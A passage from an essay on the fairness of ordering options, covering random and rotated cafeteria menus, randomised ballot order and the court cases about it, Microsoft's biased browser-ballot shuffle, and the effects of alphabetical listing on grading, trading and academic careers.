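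The review adds, citing Matt Cavanagh, that a procedure can prevent partiality without giving equal chances, or the reverse. Suppose one manager has taken a bribe from the apple grower and another from the baker, and they toss a coin for the right to arrange the counter. Each food has an even chance of coming first, but whichever does will be there because of a bribe. Conversely, a director who lists dishes in the order in which the vans arrive may favour nobody, yet the baker across the street has a better chance of coming first than a grower 50 miles away.

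### Picking and choosing

Elster borrows the distinction between choosing and picking from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. People choose when they have a reason to prefer the option they take, and pick when they must take one without such a reason. A shopper in front of identical cans of Campbell's tomato soup and a director deciding which of two equally good soups to list first can only pick.

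The director could write down whichever soup comes to mind first, but that may be her favourite. Elster describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers who select patients for a new treatment may unconsciously choose the healthier ones. They randomise to prevent this, and the director could too. But somebody still has to decide which soup is heads. A second lottery could settle that, but somebody would have to match its outcomes to the soups too. If the coin is fair, it doesn't matter who does the matching. If the parties distrust the coin, Elster suggests that one of them name the random event and the other match its outcomes to the options, much as one child cuts a cake and the other takes the first slice.

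The event need not be a coin toss. Thomas Gataker, who wrote a treatise on lots in 1619, imagined two travellers who let the flight of the next bird decide their road. Elster thinks such a "natural lottery" can be fair as long as neither party can predict or influence it, and that using an unknown past event rules out influence. However, Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough, and that losers are also owed a true statement that the result could easily have gone the other way. A baker who comes second because of a digit in an old census could reply that the matter was settled before he entered, which he could not say after a fresh coin toss.

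### One draw or many

In the earlier example, 45 of 100 customers always choose dish A, 30 always choose B, and 25 take whichever comes first. If the director tosses one coin to set the order for everybody, A sells either 70 portions or 45. The average is 57.5, but A never sells close to that. If only the better-selling dish will stay on the menu, the toss determines which one stays, because A either outsells B by 70 to 30 or loses by 55 to 45.

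Suppose instead that each customer gets a menu with its own random order. A then sells 45 portions plus one for each order-follower who sees it first. On average, 12.5 order-followers see A first, with a standard deviation of √(25 × ½ × ½) = 2.5. A sells between 55 and 60 portions about three-quarters of the time. B, which has fewer consistent choosers, outsells A only if four or fewer of the 25 order-followers see A first, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,200.

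A cafeteria can also toss a coin every morning. After 30 days, A's average share would typically be within two or three points of 57.5%. But an election happens only once, so a candidate who loses a single draw for the whole electorate has no later draws to offset it.

Rotation uses a schedule instead of a random draw. If A comes first on every second menu, and the order-followers are spread evenly among the menus, A gets its 57.5%. But a schedule can coincide with something else, as when California's rotation put George W. Bush first in districts with more registered Republicans. The director could print 50 menus in each order and shuffle the stack, so that each dish comes first exactly half the time and nobody can predict who will get which menu. Elster describes a similar method, *stratified randomisation*, for allocating kidneys. It would fix how many go to older and younger patients,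 then choose randomly within each group.

Rotation takes more care with longer lists, because moving the first dish to the bottom each time keeps most of the same neighbours together. With four dishes, the director can avoid this by using the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each dish then appears in each place once and comes straight after each of the others once. With three dishes, she needs all six orders for the same balance.

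Broome's account of fairness favours sharing first place over drawing for it once. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that people with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount of the good, even if that is none. A lottery for one kidney can't achieve this, because only one patient gets it. Stone denies that having had a chance makes up for losing. If it did, the losers should get a larger chance than the winner, which is impossible. Makers who take turns at the top don't need such compensation, because each gets an equal share of the place itself. A hospital could also treat two patients equally by throwing the kidney away, but first place can't be withheld from everyone. If the director removes the first dish from her counter, the next one becomes first.

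### The pull towards equal shares

Under rotation, A's 57.5% is below the 60% of consistent choosers who prefer it. To see why, let c be A's share among consistent choosers and f the proportion of customers who follow the order. If rotation splits the order-followers evenly, A's share is

(1 − f)c + f/2 = c − f(c − ½).

Rotation therefore moves A's share a fraction f of the way towards one half. Here f is ¼ and A starts 10 points above one half, so A loses 2.5 points. In the earlier election between Lopez and Reed, ¾ of voters followed the order, so Lopez fell from 80% to 57.5%.

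The share can't cross one half, so whichever of the two options leads among consistent choosers stays ahead. A smaller lead may not matter in an election for a single seat, but it does if a proposal needs 60% of the vote to pass, or if the director orders next week's ingredients in proportion to sales. With ten dishes and order-followers who always take the first, rotation pulls each dish's share towards a tenth, so the popular dishes' shares fall more. These calculations also assume that every option gains equally from coming first, which isn't always true on real ballots.

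So a random order is neutral in procedure, but whether it is neutral in effect depends on the baseline. If the order-followers would otherwise have split evenly, its average result exactly matches what customers would have chosen. Compared with equal shares, it gives A 7.5 points too many on average. If only 10 of the 25 order-followers prefer A, then 55 customers prefer it in all, and a random order gives A an average of 2.5 points more than that.

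Each order-follower still takes whichever dish comes first, so on average half of them get the one they prefer, whatever their preferences are. A director who knows nothing about those preferences may find this a reasonable hedge, since a fixed order could satisfy all 25 or none. But if she knows that 15 of them prefer B, she can satisfy more of them by putting B first every time.

### Would anyone want a random cafeteria?

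Sunstein and Thaler asked whether anyone would advocate choosing the food in their cafeteria example at random, and they expected the answer to be no. An example from Elster helps to explain why. Suppose a teacher grades a class correctly, then marks one in ten A papers down to a B at random so that students with a B needn't feel bad about it. If everyone knew this, some students with a B would insist on the correct grades. A cafeteria director who knows that fruit is better for children than cake, and that children eat more of whatever comes first, would also be ignoring a good reason if she tossed a coin to decide the order.

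Pedersen gives the director a further reason not to randomise. The director can't avoid contributing to what people choose, so Pedersen argues that it is often legitimately up to the director which behaviour to contribute to. A cook who would rather not help to sell cake can put it last without imposing her judgment on anyone. This seems right for a cook, but an election official doesn't have the same freedom, because her job requires her not to act on a preference between the candidates.

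Voters and officials sometimes wanted a random order. In seventeenth-century England, counties sent two members to Parliament, and even when only two candidates stood, they could quarrel over who came first. Elster quotes local justices who proposed that a pair of candidates meet at Chelmsford the evening before and draw lots, so that chance would settle the order "without touch to either of your credit". If the justices had ranked the two men themselves, one would have learned that his neighbours thought less of him.

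Grill calls randomising between designs silly. Elster's explanation for this reaction is that people want reasons for what they do and dislike admitting that they have none. He describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky asked people to take one of two apartments or keep looking, at the risk of losing both. More people kept looking when both apartments were quite good but one was cheaper and the other was nearer campus than when both were fairly poor but one was cheaper and nearer. They seem to have cared more about a clear decision than a good apartment. If a random order of two equally good soups seems silly for the same reason, that feeling isn't much of an argument against randomising.

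A random order is also inconvenient. Staff would have to move the food, and regular customers would have to search for the soup. This inconvenience falls partly on consistent choosers, who get the same dish anyway. It is trivial for two names on a scientific paper, but a library that shuffled its shelves would be almost useless.

### Harmful orders

Ivanković and Moles raise the more serious problem that a director who truly randomises can't veto the result, so the draw may give the most prominent place to the iron-enriched food that could harm some of her customers. If she rules that arrangement out, she is already designing the counter with its effects in mind. They ask why she shouldn't then also rule out arrangements that have no benefit.

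Ruling out some orders doesn't have to settle the choice among the rest. Five dishes have 120 possible orders. If the director bars the iron-enriched dish from first place, 96 remain, and each of the other four dishes comes first in 24 of them, so her judgment about iron doesn't favour any of those four over another.

Some vetoes do much more. If she instead bars every order in which cake comes before fruit, 60 remain. Fruit comes first in 24 of these, cake in none, and each of the other three dishes in 12. Fruit has gained all of cake's chance of coming first. Ten vetoes of this kind, one for each pair of dishes, could leave only one order, with no random choice left to make. So Ivanković and Moles are right that vetoes can bring back the planner's own ranking, but the director can work out how far each veto does so, and accepting the first veto doesn't commit her to accepting the others.

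Stone's rule suggests that she might stop at clear reasons that suppliers can accept before the draw, such as the danger of iron to some customers. If she also asks whether lentil soup is slightly better for people than tomato, her own taste or a supplier's gift could easily affect the answer. Other institutions also combine judgment with chance. Elster reports that Israel ranked applicants for public housing by points, then held lotteries for the best homes among those with many points and for less attractive homes among those with fewer.

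Ivanković and Moles doubt that such a limited draw eliminates choice architecture. They are right, but nobody controls which of the 96 orders is drawn, and that is enough for Wilkinson's argument about control. In any case, order is a poor safety measure. Moving a food from first place to third doesn't make it safe for the customers it endangers, and a clear label would protect them better.

### Layouts that are hard to randomise

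Ivanković and Moles also find it hard to imagine a random park, or a doctor who randomises how she describes a treatment, and they aren't sure what a random cafeteria would be. A line of dishes, at least, is fairly simple to randomise, because anyone can write out the 120 orders of five dishes and draw one. A kitchen's walls and sockets may fix some dishes in place, but the director can still shuffle the others.

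A park has no comparable list of possibilities. The lawn has a ½ chance if the city draws between a lawn and a garden, but a ⅓ chance if it draws between a lawn, a rose garden and a Zen garden. Elster similarly objects to treating all outcomes as equally probable when we know nothing about them, since logic doesn't tell us how to divide them up. The city's lottery would therefore depend heavily on the judgment of whoever drew up the list of designs.

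The doctor's case is in between. Sunstein and Thaler note that patients are far more likely to agree to a procedure if they hear that 90% of people who have it are alive after five years than if they hear that 10% are dead. A doctor could toss a coin to decide which figure to give, but a patient who came for help could reasonably object to that. The doctor would do better to give both figures, and could then toss a coin just to decide their order.

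### Is the decision to randomise neutral?

Elster, following Gataker, emphasises that people who hold a lottery have intentionally chosen a mechanism that has no intentions. That choice can favour an option. Switching to rotation raises A's sales from 45 portions to 57.5 if B has always come first, but lowers them from 70 to 57.5 if A has. A's maker would probably support the reform in the first case and oppose it in the second. A director who introduces it to help A is not neutral in intention, even if her coin is fair. One who introduces it because she can't tell which dish is better, or thinks it isn't her place to judge, is neutral in both intention and justification.

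She also has to decide what counts as one option. Elster describes a court case about jury selection in Atlantic City, where the list for the draw had about 180,000 names for an age group of only 130,000 people. Almost 40% of them had two chances of being selected. A camera maker could get the same advantage on purpose by entering three nearly identical models. If two rivals enter one camera each, that maker has a 3/5 chance of the top place in a random order. Giving each maker one ticket instead reduces the chance to 1/3, but a maker with three very different cameras may reasonably complain that they count as only one option.

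## Random order on ballots and browser choice screens

*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) reports that thirteen American states now fully randomise the order of candidates on their ballots, and that most of them started in 2019 or later. The states don't all shuffle the same thing, and some of their methods are fairer than others.

### What officials shuffle

The simplest method is to draw the candidates' names separately for each office. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for election officials, calls this inefficient and recommends drawing the letters of the alphabet once to set the order for the whole state, as California does. Anyone with the list of letters can then check any ballot against it. The guide recommends a bingo cage or a lottery machine over a computer, because onlookers can see how they work. It also advises states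 to publish the order only after the deadline for candidates to register.

This convenience makes the order somewhat less fair. California's method gives candidates a smaller chance of coming first if they share an initial with a rival. North Carolina keeps the usual alphabet but draws the letter at which it starts, so if officials draw W, the list runs from W to Z and then from A to V. Among the guide's five sample candidates (Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams), Tawa comes first if officials draw any of the eight letters from M to T, but Williams only if they draw U, V or W. North Carolina also decides at random whether the alphabet runs forwards or backwards, which removes much of this inequality.

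| Chance of coming first | Random starting letter | Random starting letter and direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 23% | 19% |
| Garcia | 15% | 17% |
| Li | 19% | 25% |
| Tawa | 31% | 21% |
| Williams | 12% | 17% |

A single draw still puts one candidate first on every ballot. California avoids this for statewide offices by rotating the order, but it uses only the single draw for city council candidates.

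Officials who rotate the order have to rotate the candidates' names rather than the letters of the alphabet. The guide suggests starting each district's list one letter further along the random alphabet. That is harmless for state assembly seats, because each district has its own candidates. But if the same five candidates stood in 26 districts, the guide's sample alphabet would put Garcia first in 16 of them and Li in only one. Garcia would lead every list that started at G or at any of the 15 letters between L and G, because no candidate's surname begins with those 15 letters.

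The Australian state of Tasmania varies the order within a single electorate. Under *Robson rotation*, named after the politician Neil Robson, printers produce many versions of the ballot paper, with the candidates in each party's column in different orders. Tasmanians rank the candidates, and a vote can pass to a voter's second choice once her first has won a seat or been eliminated. A voter who numbers the names from top to bottom therefore helps the second name as well as the first. The versions need to vary which candidate follows which, as well as who comes first, or the candidate listed below a popular colleague would keep collecting the votes passed on from that colleague.

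### What American courts have said

Most American states still use a fixed rule, and some put the winner of the last election first. North Dakota used to reserve the first column of its ballot for the party that had won the most votes in the previous congressional election, and it listed independents last. Harley McLain, who ran for Congress there in 1978 and won 1.5% of the vote, sued over this order the day before the election.

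In *Harley McLain v. Ben Meier* (1980), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, struck down North Dakota's ballot-order law. McLain's expert estimated the advantage of being listed first at five per cent or more, and the state offered no studies to the contrary. The judges asked only whether the law had a rational basis, which is the most lenient test American courts use. North Dakota argued that its order was convenient for the great majority of voters. The judges replied that this served supporters of the incumbent and major parties at the expense of everyone else.

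North Dakota's rule treated the parties' names alike, since any party could come first by winning. The Eighth Circuit rejected the rule because the state had no good reason to order parties by past votes. The court didn't require states to treat all candidates identically, and McLain lost his separate complaint that the ballot crowded all the independents into one column. The court also cited cases in which challengers lost because they couldn't prove that order mattered enough.

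For every office, Florida lists first the party that won the last election for governor. Democracy Docket recounts that a district court held that the state was taking "a side in partisan elections", but the Eleventh Circuit threw out that judgment in *Nancy Carola Jacobsen v. Florida Secretary of State* (2020). According to Saunders, in *Court adds to fight over ballot order law*, the majority held that the Democrats behind the case had no standing, meaning no injury that entitled them to sue, and that they had sued the wrong official. It also called ballot order a "political question", which federal courts leave to the elected branches. The vote was 2 to 1. Ballot Access News called the political question holding ludicrous, because federal courts had been deciding such cases for fifty years.

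The Ninth Circuit's *Mecinas v. Hobbs* (2022) disagreed with the Florida ruling on both standing and political questions. Arizona orders the parties on each county's ballots by their votes there in the last election for governor. Democrats complained that Republicans had come first on most voters' ballots in all but a handful of general elections since the law passed in 1979. The judges held that a party suffers an injury if the state makes it compete at a disadvantage. They didn't decide whether the law was constitutional, because the size of the effect was a matter for a trial. The State of Arizona's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2022) asked the full court to reconsider, citing the conflict between the two rulings.

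Part of this disagreement is about the baseline for judging fairness. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to let federal courts decide when an electoral map favours one party too much. A judge deciding that would need some idea of how many seats each party ought to win. Ballot order seems easier to judge, because a court can require equal turns at the top without deciding how many votes anyone deserves. It is less clear how much ballot order affects the vote. McLain's expert estimated an effect of at least five per cent, but Ho and Imai found almost none for the major parties in California's general elections.

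The Arizona plaintiffs contrasted the state's rule with "politically neutral" orders, citing alphabetical order and drawing lots as examples. Arizona's supreme court had struck down alphabetical listing in 1958, in a case that the Eighth Circuit cites. Alphabetical order can be neutral between parties and still favor candidates whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

Minnesota does the opposite of North Dakota. It lists the major parties in reverse order of their average vote at the last state election, so the weakest comes first. In 2020 a federal district court suspended this law and ordered a lottery instead. *But I Want to Be First* (2020), a post on the case, argues that the lottery didn't fix the harm the court had identified and that better remedies were available. If a lottery sets one order for the whole state, one party still gets first place on every ballot, as it would under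 the old law.

### Unequal gains from a fair draw

Being listed first may also help some candidates more than others. Freeder and colleagues studied this in 29,076 nonpartisan local elections in California from 1995 to 2021, all of which used the random alphabet to order candidates. They used software to infer candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, then compared the vote shares of candidates listed first with those of the rest.

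Candidates listed first got 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%, but most of that gap arises because some races have more candidates than others. Suppose order had no effect, and one race had two equally popular candidates while another had eight. The two first-listed candidates would average 31% and the other eight 17%, because half the candidates in the small race are listed first but only an eighth of those in the large one. After adjusting for this, Freeder and colleagues find that being listed first adds 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. It raises her chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 points, much as Meredith and Salant found.

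Among candidates who didn't already hold the office, being listed first added 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white ones. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time. Women gained slightly more than men, but that difference could easily be chance. The ethnic gap appeared in local elections held on the same day as national ones, when many voters know little about the local candidates, and it almost vanished in local elections held separately. It was widest in the most Republican counties, where non-white candidates gained about three points and white candidates about one.

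Freeder and colleagues suggest that being listed first draws attention to candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook, or that it offsets stereotypes about them. The results are consistent with both. But in a race between one white and one non-white candidate, the two must gain equally from being listed first. If the white candidate would get 53% when listed first and 50% when listed second, her opponent would get 50% when first and 47% when second, so each gains three points. Non-white candidates' larger gain must therefore come from races with more than two candidates, or from non-white candidates standing more often in races where order matters more. The study adjusts for year, county and type of office, which probably removes some of the effect of standing in different races, but not all of it.

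In two-candidate races in the less Democratic counties, non-white candidates listed first did about as well as white candidates listed first, but those listed second got about three points less than white candidates in the same position. On those figures, non-white candidates are at a disadvantage only when the draw puts them second. Their larger gain from being listed first doesn't mean that the lottery favours them, because they also lose more when they aren't first.

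The draw is neutral in procedure, since ethnicity did not affect a candidate's chance of being listed first. But being listed first helped non-white candidates more than white ones, so their results depended more on luck. Rotation would reduce this inequality without removing it. In a race with five candidates, each would be first on a fifth of the ballots and get roughly a fifth of the gain, or about 0.4 points for a non-white candidate and 0.2 for a white one.

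### Europe's browser ballot

Competition regulators in Europe faced a similar problem with web browsers. In 2007 the Norwegian company Opera complained that Microsoft was shutting out rivals by including Internet Explorer in Windows, which ran on about 90% of personal computers. Microsoft eventually offered to show European users a *choice screen*, a page from which they could install other browsers. Many of these users were likely to be order-followers. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009 relating to a proceeding under Article 102* (2009) reports a survey in which 62% of Windows users didn't feel well enough informed to compare browsers.

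Microsoft first proposed listing browsers by market share, according to Jenny Boriss in *Microsoft Proposes a Browser Ballot for European Windows Users, it is Not Awesome* (2009). Boriss, who worked on the rival browser Firefox, says the Commission rejected this because it considered Internet Explorer's share unfair. In October 2009, Microsoft proposed alphabetical order by company instead. MacRumors' *Microsoft Modifies European 'Browser Ballot' to Eliminate Safari's Advantage* (2009) gives the resulting list: Apple's Safari, Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Internet Explorer, Mozilla's Firefox and Opera.

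Boriss objected that people who only want to get past a screen tend to treat the first item as the recommended one. With Safari first, the list would seem to recommend a browser that few Windows users wanted, since it had 2.6% of the market. She suggested a random order, or an order of popularity with Internet Explorer moved to the end, which would have put Firefox first. As a compromise, she later suggested a lottery weighted by market share, in which Firefox would come first about half the time and Safari about 5% of the time. That would be fair if popularity gave a browser a stronger claim to first place, but the makers of new browsers would probably dispute that it does.

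The Commission received 19 responses to Microsoft's plan. Most raised concerns about the order, and some argued that it would favour the browsers on the left and in the middle, where Internet Explorer would appear. In December, Microsoft promised in its *Commitments* (2009) to show the five most widely used browsers in a new random order each time the screen appeared. Users who scrolled sideways would see seven more, also in random order. Each company could enter only one browser, so none could improve its chances by entering several similar ones.

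The division into two groups was not random. The Commission defended it by arguing that market share reflects what consumers prefer, except for Internet Explorer, whose share it attributed to Windows. The fifth most popular browser had 3.8% of use in Europe, and all the smaller ones together had 0.45%. Listing every browser in one random order would have treated them more equally but might have hidden the ones most people wanted. Only the order within each group could be neutral in justification.

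### Why the shuffle failed

The screen reached users around 1 March 2010. A Slovak technology site, DSL.sk, had already reported that the order didn't look random. Rob Weir, an IBM employee and longtime critic of Microsoft, explained why in *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle* (2010). He ran the screen's code 10,000 times in Internet Explorer. A random order would have put each browser in each place about 2,000 times.

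| | Times first | Times last |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 1,304 | 5,034 |
| Firefox | 2,099 | 1,248 |
| Opera | 2,132 | 2,542 |
| Chrome | 2,595 | 571 |
| Safari | 1,870 | 605 |

Microsoft's programmer had used a sorting routine, which orders a list by comparing two items at a time according to a rule the programmer supplies. This rule answered every comparison at random. But sorting routines avoid some comparisons by relying on earlier answers. Once a routine has put Chrome before Opera and Opera before Safari, it doesn't need to compare Chrome with Safari.

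A simple routine shows how this can produce a bias. It starts with the list (A, B, C) and tosses a coin to decide whether A and B swap places. A second toss decides whether C moves ahead of the item now in second place. If C moves, a third toss decides whether it moves up again; otherwise the routine stops. C therefore ends up last half the time instead of a third of the time. Other routines produce other biases, which probably explains why the same code gave different results in Firefox, where Safari was last in 5,318 of 10,000 runs.

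No such routine can be exactly fair with three or more items. If a routine makes at most k comparisons, and each works like a coin toss, the probability of any particular order is a whole number divided by 2ᵏ. Five browsers have 120 possible orders, so each order should have a probability of 1/120. No whole number divided by 2ᵏ equals 1/120, because 120 is divisible by three and no power of two is.

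Weir recommended the *Fisher-Yates shuffle*, a method from 1938. It picks one of the five browsers at random and swaps it into last place. It then picks one of the other four for fourth place, one of the remaining three for third, and one of the remaining two for second, which leaves one browser for first. Each sequence of picks produces a different order, and each has a probability of ⅕ × ¼ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/120.

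A programmer can easily get this wrong too, by picking from the whole list at every step. With three items, that gives 27 equally likely sequences of picks, which Science Focus points out can't be divided equally among the six possible orders.

When Weir ran the Fisher-Yates shuffle 10,000 times, each browser appeared in each place between 1,906 and 2,092 times. But a program that kept the browsers in a fixed circle and randomly chose only the starting point would produce similar counts. To check that the order was uniformly random, an auditor would have to count how often each of the 120 possible orders appeared.

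Microsoft corrected the code within days, and The Register's *Microsoft rejiggers EU browser ballot after complaints* (2010) reports that Weir found the new order random. Some people had suspected that Microsoft secretly knew last place was the best. Weir thought the fault was a beginner's mistake, and told IT World Canada that the greater failure was that nobody caught it. If he was right, whoever wrote the code meant the original order to be neutral and didn't know that the procedure favoured some browsers.

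The effect on users' choices is harder to establish. Microsoft promised to report to the Commission how many people saw the screen and how often they clicked on each browser's links. The indicators listed in its commitments didn't include each browser's position when people clicked on it, which the Commission would have needed to measure a position effect.

### Choice screens on phones

Microsoft's obligation to show the screen ended in December 2014, but the EU later put the idea into a general law, the Digital Markets Act. Since March 2024, the Act has required the largest technology companies to offer users a choice of default browser and search engine. Apple's choice screen for iPhones lists browsers in random order. A phone shows only a few names at a time, so a low place could be a serious disadvantage if users chose before scrolling down. Apple now makes users scroll through the whole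 list before they can choose, so every browser appears on the screen, though a user in a hurry may still go back to the first name she recognised.

If Apple records the order each user saw, it can measure the position effect much as Ho and Imai did for candidates, by comparing how often people choose a browser when it is listed first with how often they choose it when it is listed lower.

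## Alphabetical order and other fixed rules

Shuffling a dozen browsers does users little harm, but a long list in random order is hard to search. In 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider published a paper with 5,134 authors in alphabetical order. A reader can find any of them in at most 13 looks by checking the middle of the list, seeing which half the name must be in, and repeating the process with that half. In a random order, she would have to read about 2,570 names on average. Times Higher Education's *End-of-alphabet surnames ‘do not harm careers’* (2016) repeats the remark that Georges Aad had "won the academic lottery" because his name came first.

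Anyone can also check alphabetical order by reading the list, whereas Rob Weir had to run Microsoft's shuffle thousands of times to show that it was biased. And once a planner has adopted the rule, nobody has a reason to bribe her over the order, because she no longer chooses it.

Someone ordering options has more freedom before she adopts a fixed rule than after. She can choose to sort people by surname or first name, and products by brand or maker. Microsoft sorted its alphabetical list of browsers by maker, which put Apple's Safari first, but sorting by product name would have put it last.

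Alphabetical order is neutral in justification, because the usual reasons for it, that it is public and easy to search, don't depend on judging some options better than others. It is not neutral in procedure, because a camera moves up the list when its maker changes its name from Zephyr to Aster, although the camera is the same. Nor is it neutral in effect if some customers are order-followers, who take the first acceptable camera they see, because it steers them toward names early in the alphabet. It mainly helps consistent choosers, who know which name they are looking for.

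### The same names every time

In *Gould v. Grubb* (1975), the Supreme Court of California considered this trade-off for ballots. Two challengers for the Santa Monica city council had sued because the city listed incumbents first. They first asked for alphabetical order, then for rotation or a lottery instead. The judges agreed that voters find names faster in alphabetical order, especially when there are many candidates, but held it unconstitutional because it "invariably reserves advantageous ballot positions" for candidates whose names come early in the alphabet. They doubted that saving time in the voting booth was important enough to justify this advantage, and noted that the city could save time by sending out sample ballots before the election.

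When a fixed rule orders the same options, the same one always comes first. Suppose the same five cameras appear on each of a hundred lists. In alphabetical order, Aster comes first on all of them. If each list has its own random order, each camera comes first 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. Aster's total is between 12 and 28 about 97% of the time. If coming first adds ten sales per list, Aster gains 1,000 sales under alphabetical order, while each camera gains about 200 under separate random orders, typically within 40 or so.

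Varying the rivals from list to list doesn't help names late in the alphabet much. Suppose each list contains a camera such as Aster and four rivals picked at random from a large catalogue. If a fraction q of the catalogue comes before that camera alphabetically, the camera is listed first with probability (1 − q)⁴.

| Share of the catalogue with earlier names | First places in 100 alphabetical lists | First places in 100 random lists |
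|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 20 |
| 50% | 6 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 20 |

These figures are averages. Even a camera whose name falls in the middle of the alphabet comes first less than a third as often as it would in a lottery.

Such differences can build up in university grading. Canvas, a program many universities use to collect and grade coursework, presents students' work to graders in surname order by default. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) analysed records from a large American university and found that work graded 50th to 60th scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces. Students with surnames late in the alphabet kept losing marks when graders followed surname order, and the gap carried over into their final course grades. Grading in roughly random order put different students at a disadvantage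 each time.

When some graders worked from Z to A, students with surnames early in the alphabet did worse. This makes it hard to attribute the gap between early and late surnames to differences between the students. The Hechinger Report puts the loss for surnames from U to Z at about 0.6 points out of 100. That hardly matters for one essay, but the next essay is unlikely to offset it.

Zax and Cauley found that the disadvantage of having a surname late in the alphabet seems to disappear by age 35 (University of Colorado Boulder, 2017). They suggest that people who are overlooked early on eventually find ways to stand out.

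### Shares and economists

Newspapers and financial websites often list companies alphabetically. In *The power of primacy*, Jacobs and Hillert (2014) compared trading in American companies while holding 35 other characteristics constant, including size, industry and press coverage. On the New York and American stock exchanges between 1995 and 2009, companies in the first 5% of the alphabet had about 13% higher turnover (the share of a company's stock that changes hands) than those in the last 25%. The published version, *Alphabetic Bias, Investor Recognition, and Trading Behavior* (2016), puts the difference in trading activity and liquidity at 5–15%.

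Companies choose their own names, so those that want attention might pick names early in the alphabet and also attract trading in other ways. Evidence from Japan makes it less likely that this fully explains why stocks listed early trade more. Lists there usually follow numerical stock codes, and Jacobs and Hillert found no alphabetical effect, but turnover was 36% higher at the start of the code list than at the end. They also showed people a list of unnamed stocks in which each stock in the first half had a nearly identical match in the second half. People picked the earlier stock of the pair far more often.

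*ABCs of Trading* (Itzkowitz, Itzkowitz and Rothbort, 2016) also found more trading in early-alphabet stocks, and attributes it to satisficing, or choosing the first acceptable option instead of searching for the best. According to Yeshiva University's *Research from Sy Syms and Seton Hall Finds Alphabetical Bias*, the pattern became evident only in 1998, when investors began to use the internet, and did not affect institutional investors. But Jacobs and Hillert find it in data going back to 1963, and find a weaker form among fund managers. Both accounts suggest that professionals are less susceptible than amateurs.

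More trading doesn't necessarily mean higher profits for shareholders. *Cognitive Biases in Asset Pricing* (2026) reports no relation between alphabetical rank and risk-adjusted returns for 492 large American companies from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs and Hillert couldn't reliably detect a difference in returns either.

The evidence on academic careers is less consistent. Economists usually list coauthors alphabetically, while most disciplines list the main contributor first. Einav and Yariv (2006), in *What's in a Surname?*, found that economists with early surnames were more likely to have tenure at the top ten American departments, even after controlling for ethnicity and country of origin. They found no such link in psychology, which doesn't list authors alphabetically. According to the blog post *More on Aauthors and Aalphabetical placement*, Einav and Yariv's graphs show that about half of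 the tenured economists in the top five departments have surnames from A to G, while in psychology the first half runs from A to about K.

But the effect fades as the sample grows to 35 departments. Yuret's *Does alphabetization significantly affect academic careers?* looked at about 9,000 full professors in nine fields. It found that early surnames were no more common in fields that list authors alphabetically than in other fields, and no more common in top departments than in lower-ranked ones. National origin mattered more, for example because many physicists are Russian. However, Weber's 2018 research review, *The effects of listing authors in alphabetical order*, found convincing evidence of discrimination.

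The first author probably gets some extra credit, but that credit probably doesn't often decide who gets a professorship. Economists do behave as though the order matters. Einav and Yariv found that those with surnames late in the alphabet were less likely to join papers with four or five authors, where a late name is most likely to be replaced by "et al."

### Inherited names and chosen names

A rule that never mentions ethnicity can still favour some ethnic groups, because surnames vary with language and ancestry. In the Canvas data, Asian students made up 31% of students with surnames from U to Z, but 14% of those with surnames from A to E. If graders work in alphabetical order, Asian students disproportionately lose marks from being graded late, though nobody intends this.

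Alphabetical order depends on the alphabet. Zeta is the sixth letter in Greek, so the surname Zorbas comes early in a Greek list and near the end of an English one. A Greek name can also have more than one English spelling, such as Hatzis or Chatzis. Abramo and D'Angelo (2017), in *Does your surname affect the citability of your publications?*, mention evidence that some researchers choose how to transcribe their names to get a better place in the order.

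Times Higher Education's *‘Surname strategies’ help authors beat citation alphabet bias* (2024) describes similar behaviour in Ali Baris Oz's study of 2,278 academics. Authors with the Dutch prefix "van" were much more likely to drop it if the rest of their surname came early in the alphabet. Authors with the Italian "De" kept it if it moved them up the alphabetical order.

Businesses can choose names that put them near the top of an alphabetical list. McDevitt (2011), in *"A" Business by Any Other Name*, found that about 21% of plumbing firms in Chicago had names beginning with "A" or a number, such as A-AAAA Sewer & Drains. Across Illinois, such firms received on average more than five times as many complaints as other plumbers, and in the Chicago area they charged 8.4% more.

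McDevitt's explanation is that the two ends of the phone book attract different customers. A homeowner with one broken pipe calls the first number, while a landlord with many broken pipes takes the time to look for a good plumber. A bad plumber does better with the homeowner, who may never need a plumber again, than with the landlord, who wouldn't hire him twice. A good plumber would rather keep his time free for the landlord. Firms at the top may also get more complaints because they have more customers, which could account for part of the fivefold difference. But if McDevitt is right, an alphabetical directory tends to put worse plumbers first, even though the publisher hasn't judged their quality.

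### Arrival, price, size and incumbency

Other fixed rules also keep favouring the same options as long as the feature they sort by stays the same. Unlike alphabetical order, most of them sort by a feature that choosers may have reason to care about.

| Rule | What the feature may track | How an option can move up |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | Language and ethnicity | Change its name |
| First to arrive | Promptness, age, distance | Arrive earlier |
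| Cheapest first | Cost to the customer | Cut its price or hide part of it |
| Largest first | Popularity | Sell more |
| Incumbents first | Experience in office | Win the previous election |

According to MIT Election Lab, some places list first on the ballot the candidate who filed her paperwork first. That may reward organisation, which voters might value, or only having a campaign office close to where candidates file. In Canvas, graders can sort work by submission time. Students who submitted early would then get the more generous marks, and a student who was late because of a job might lose marks in addition to any late penalty. Japanese stock codes roughly follow the order in which companies joined the exchange, so a new company can't get ahead of established ones by acting sooner.

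If people can choose when to arrive, it is also hard to separate the effect of their position from the effort they made to get it. *Understanding the impact of the alphabetical ordering of names in user interfaces* (2020) cites Haque and Ginsparg's finding that a paper's position in announcements from the preprint server arXiv correlates with its citations. Authors who rush to be first may have better papers or promote them harder. Randomised lists avoid this problem. World Economic Forum (2015) describes a study by Novarese and Wilson in which economics papers that came first by chance got more downloads, particularly in longer lists.

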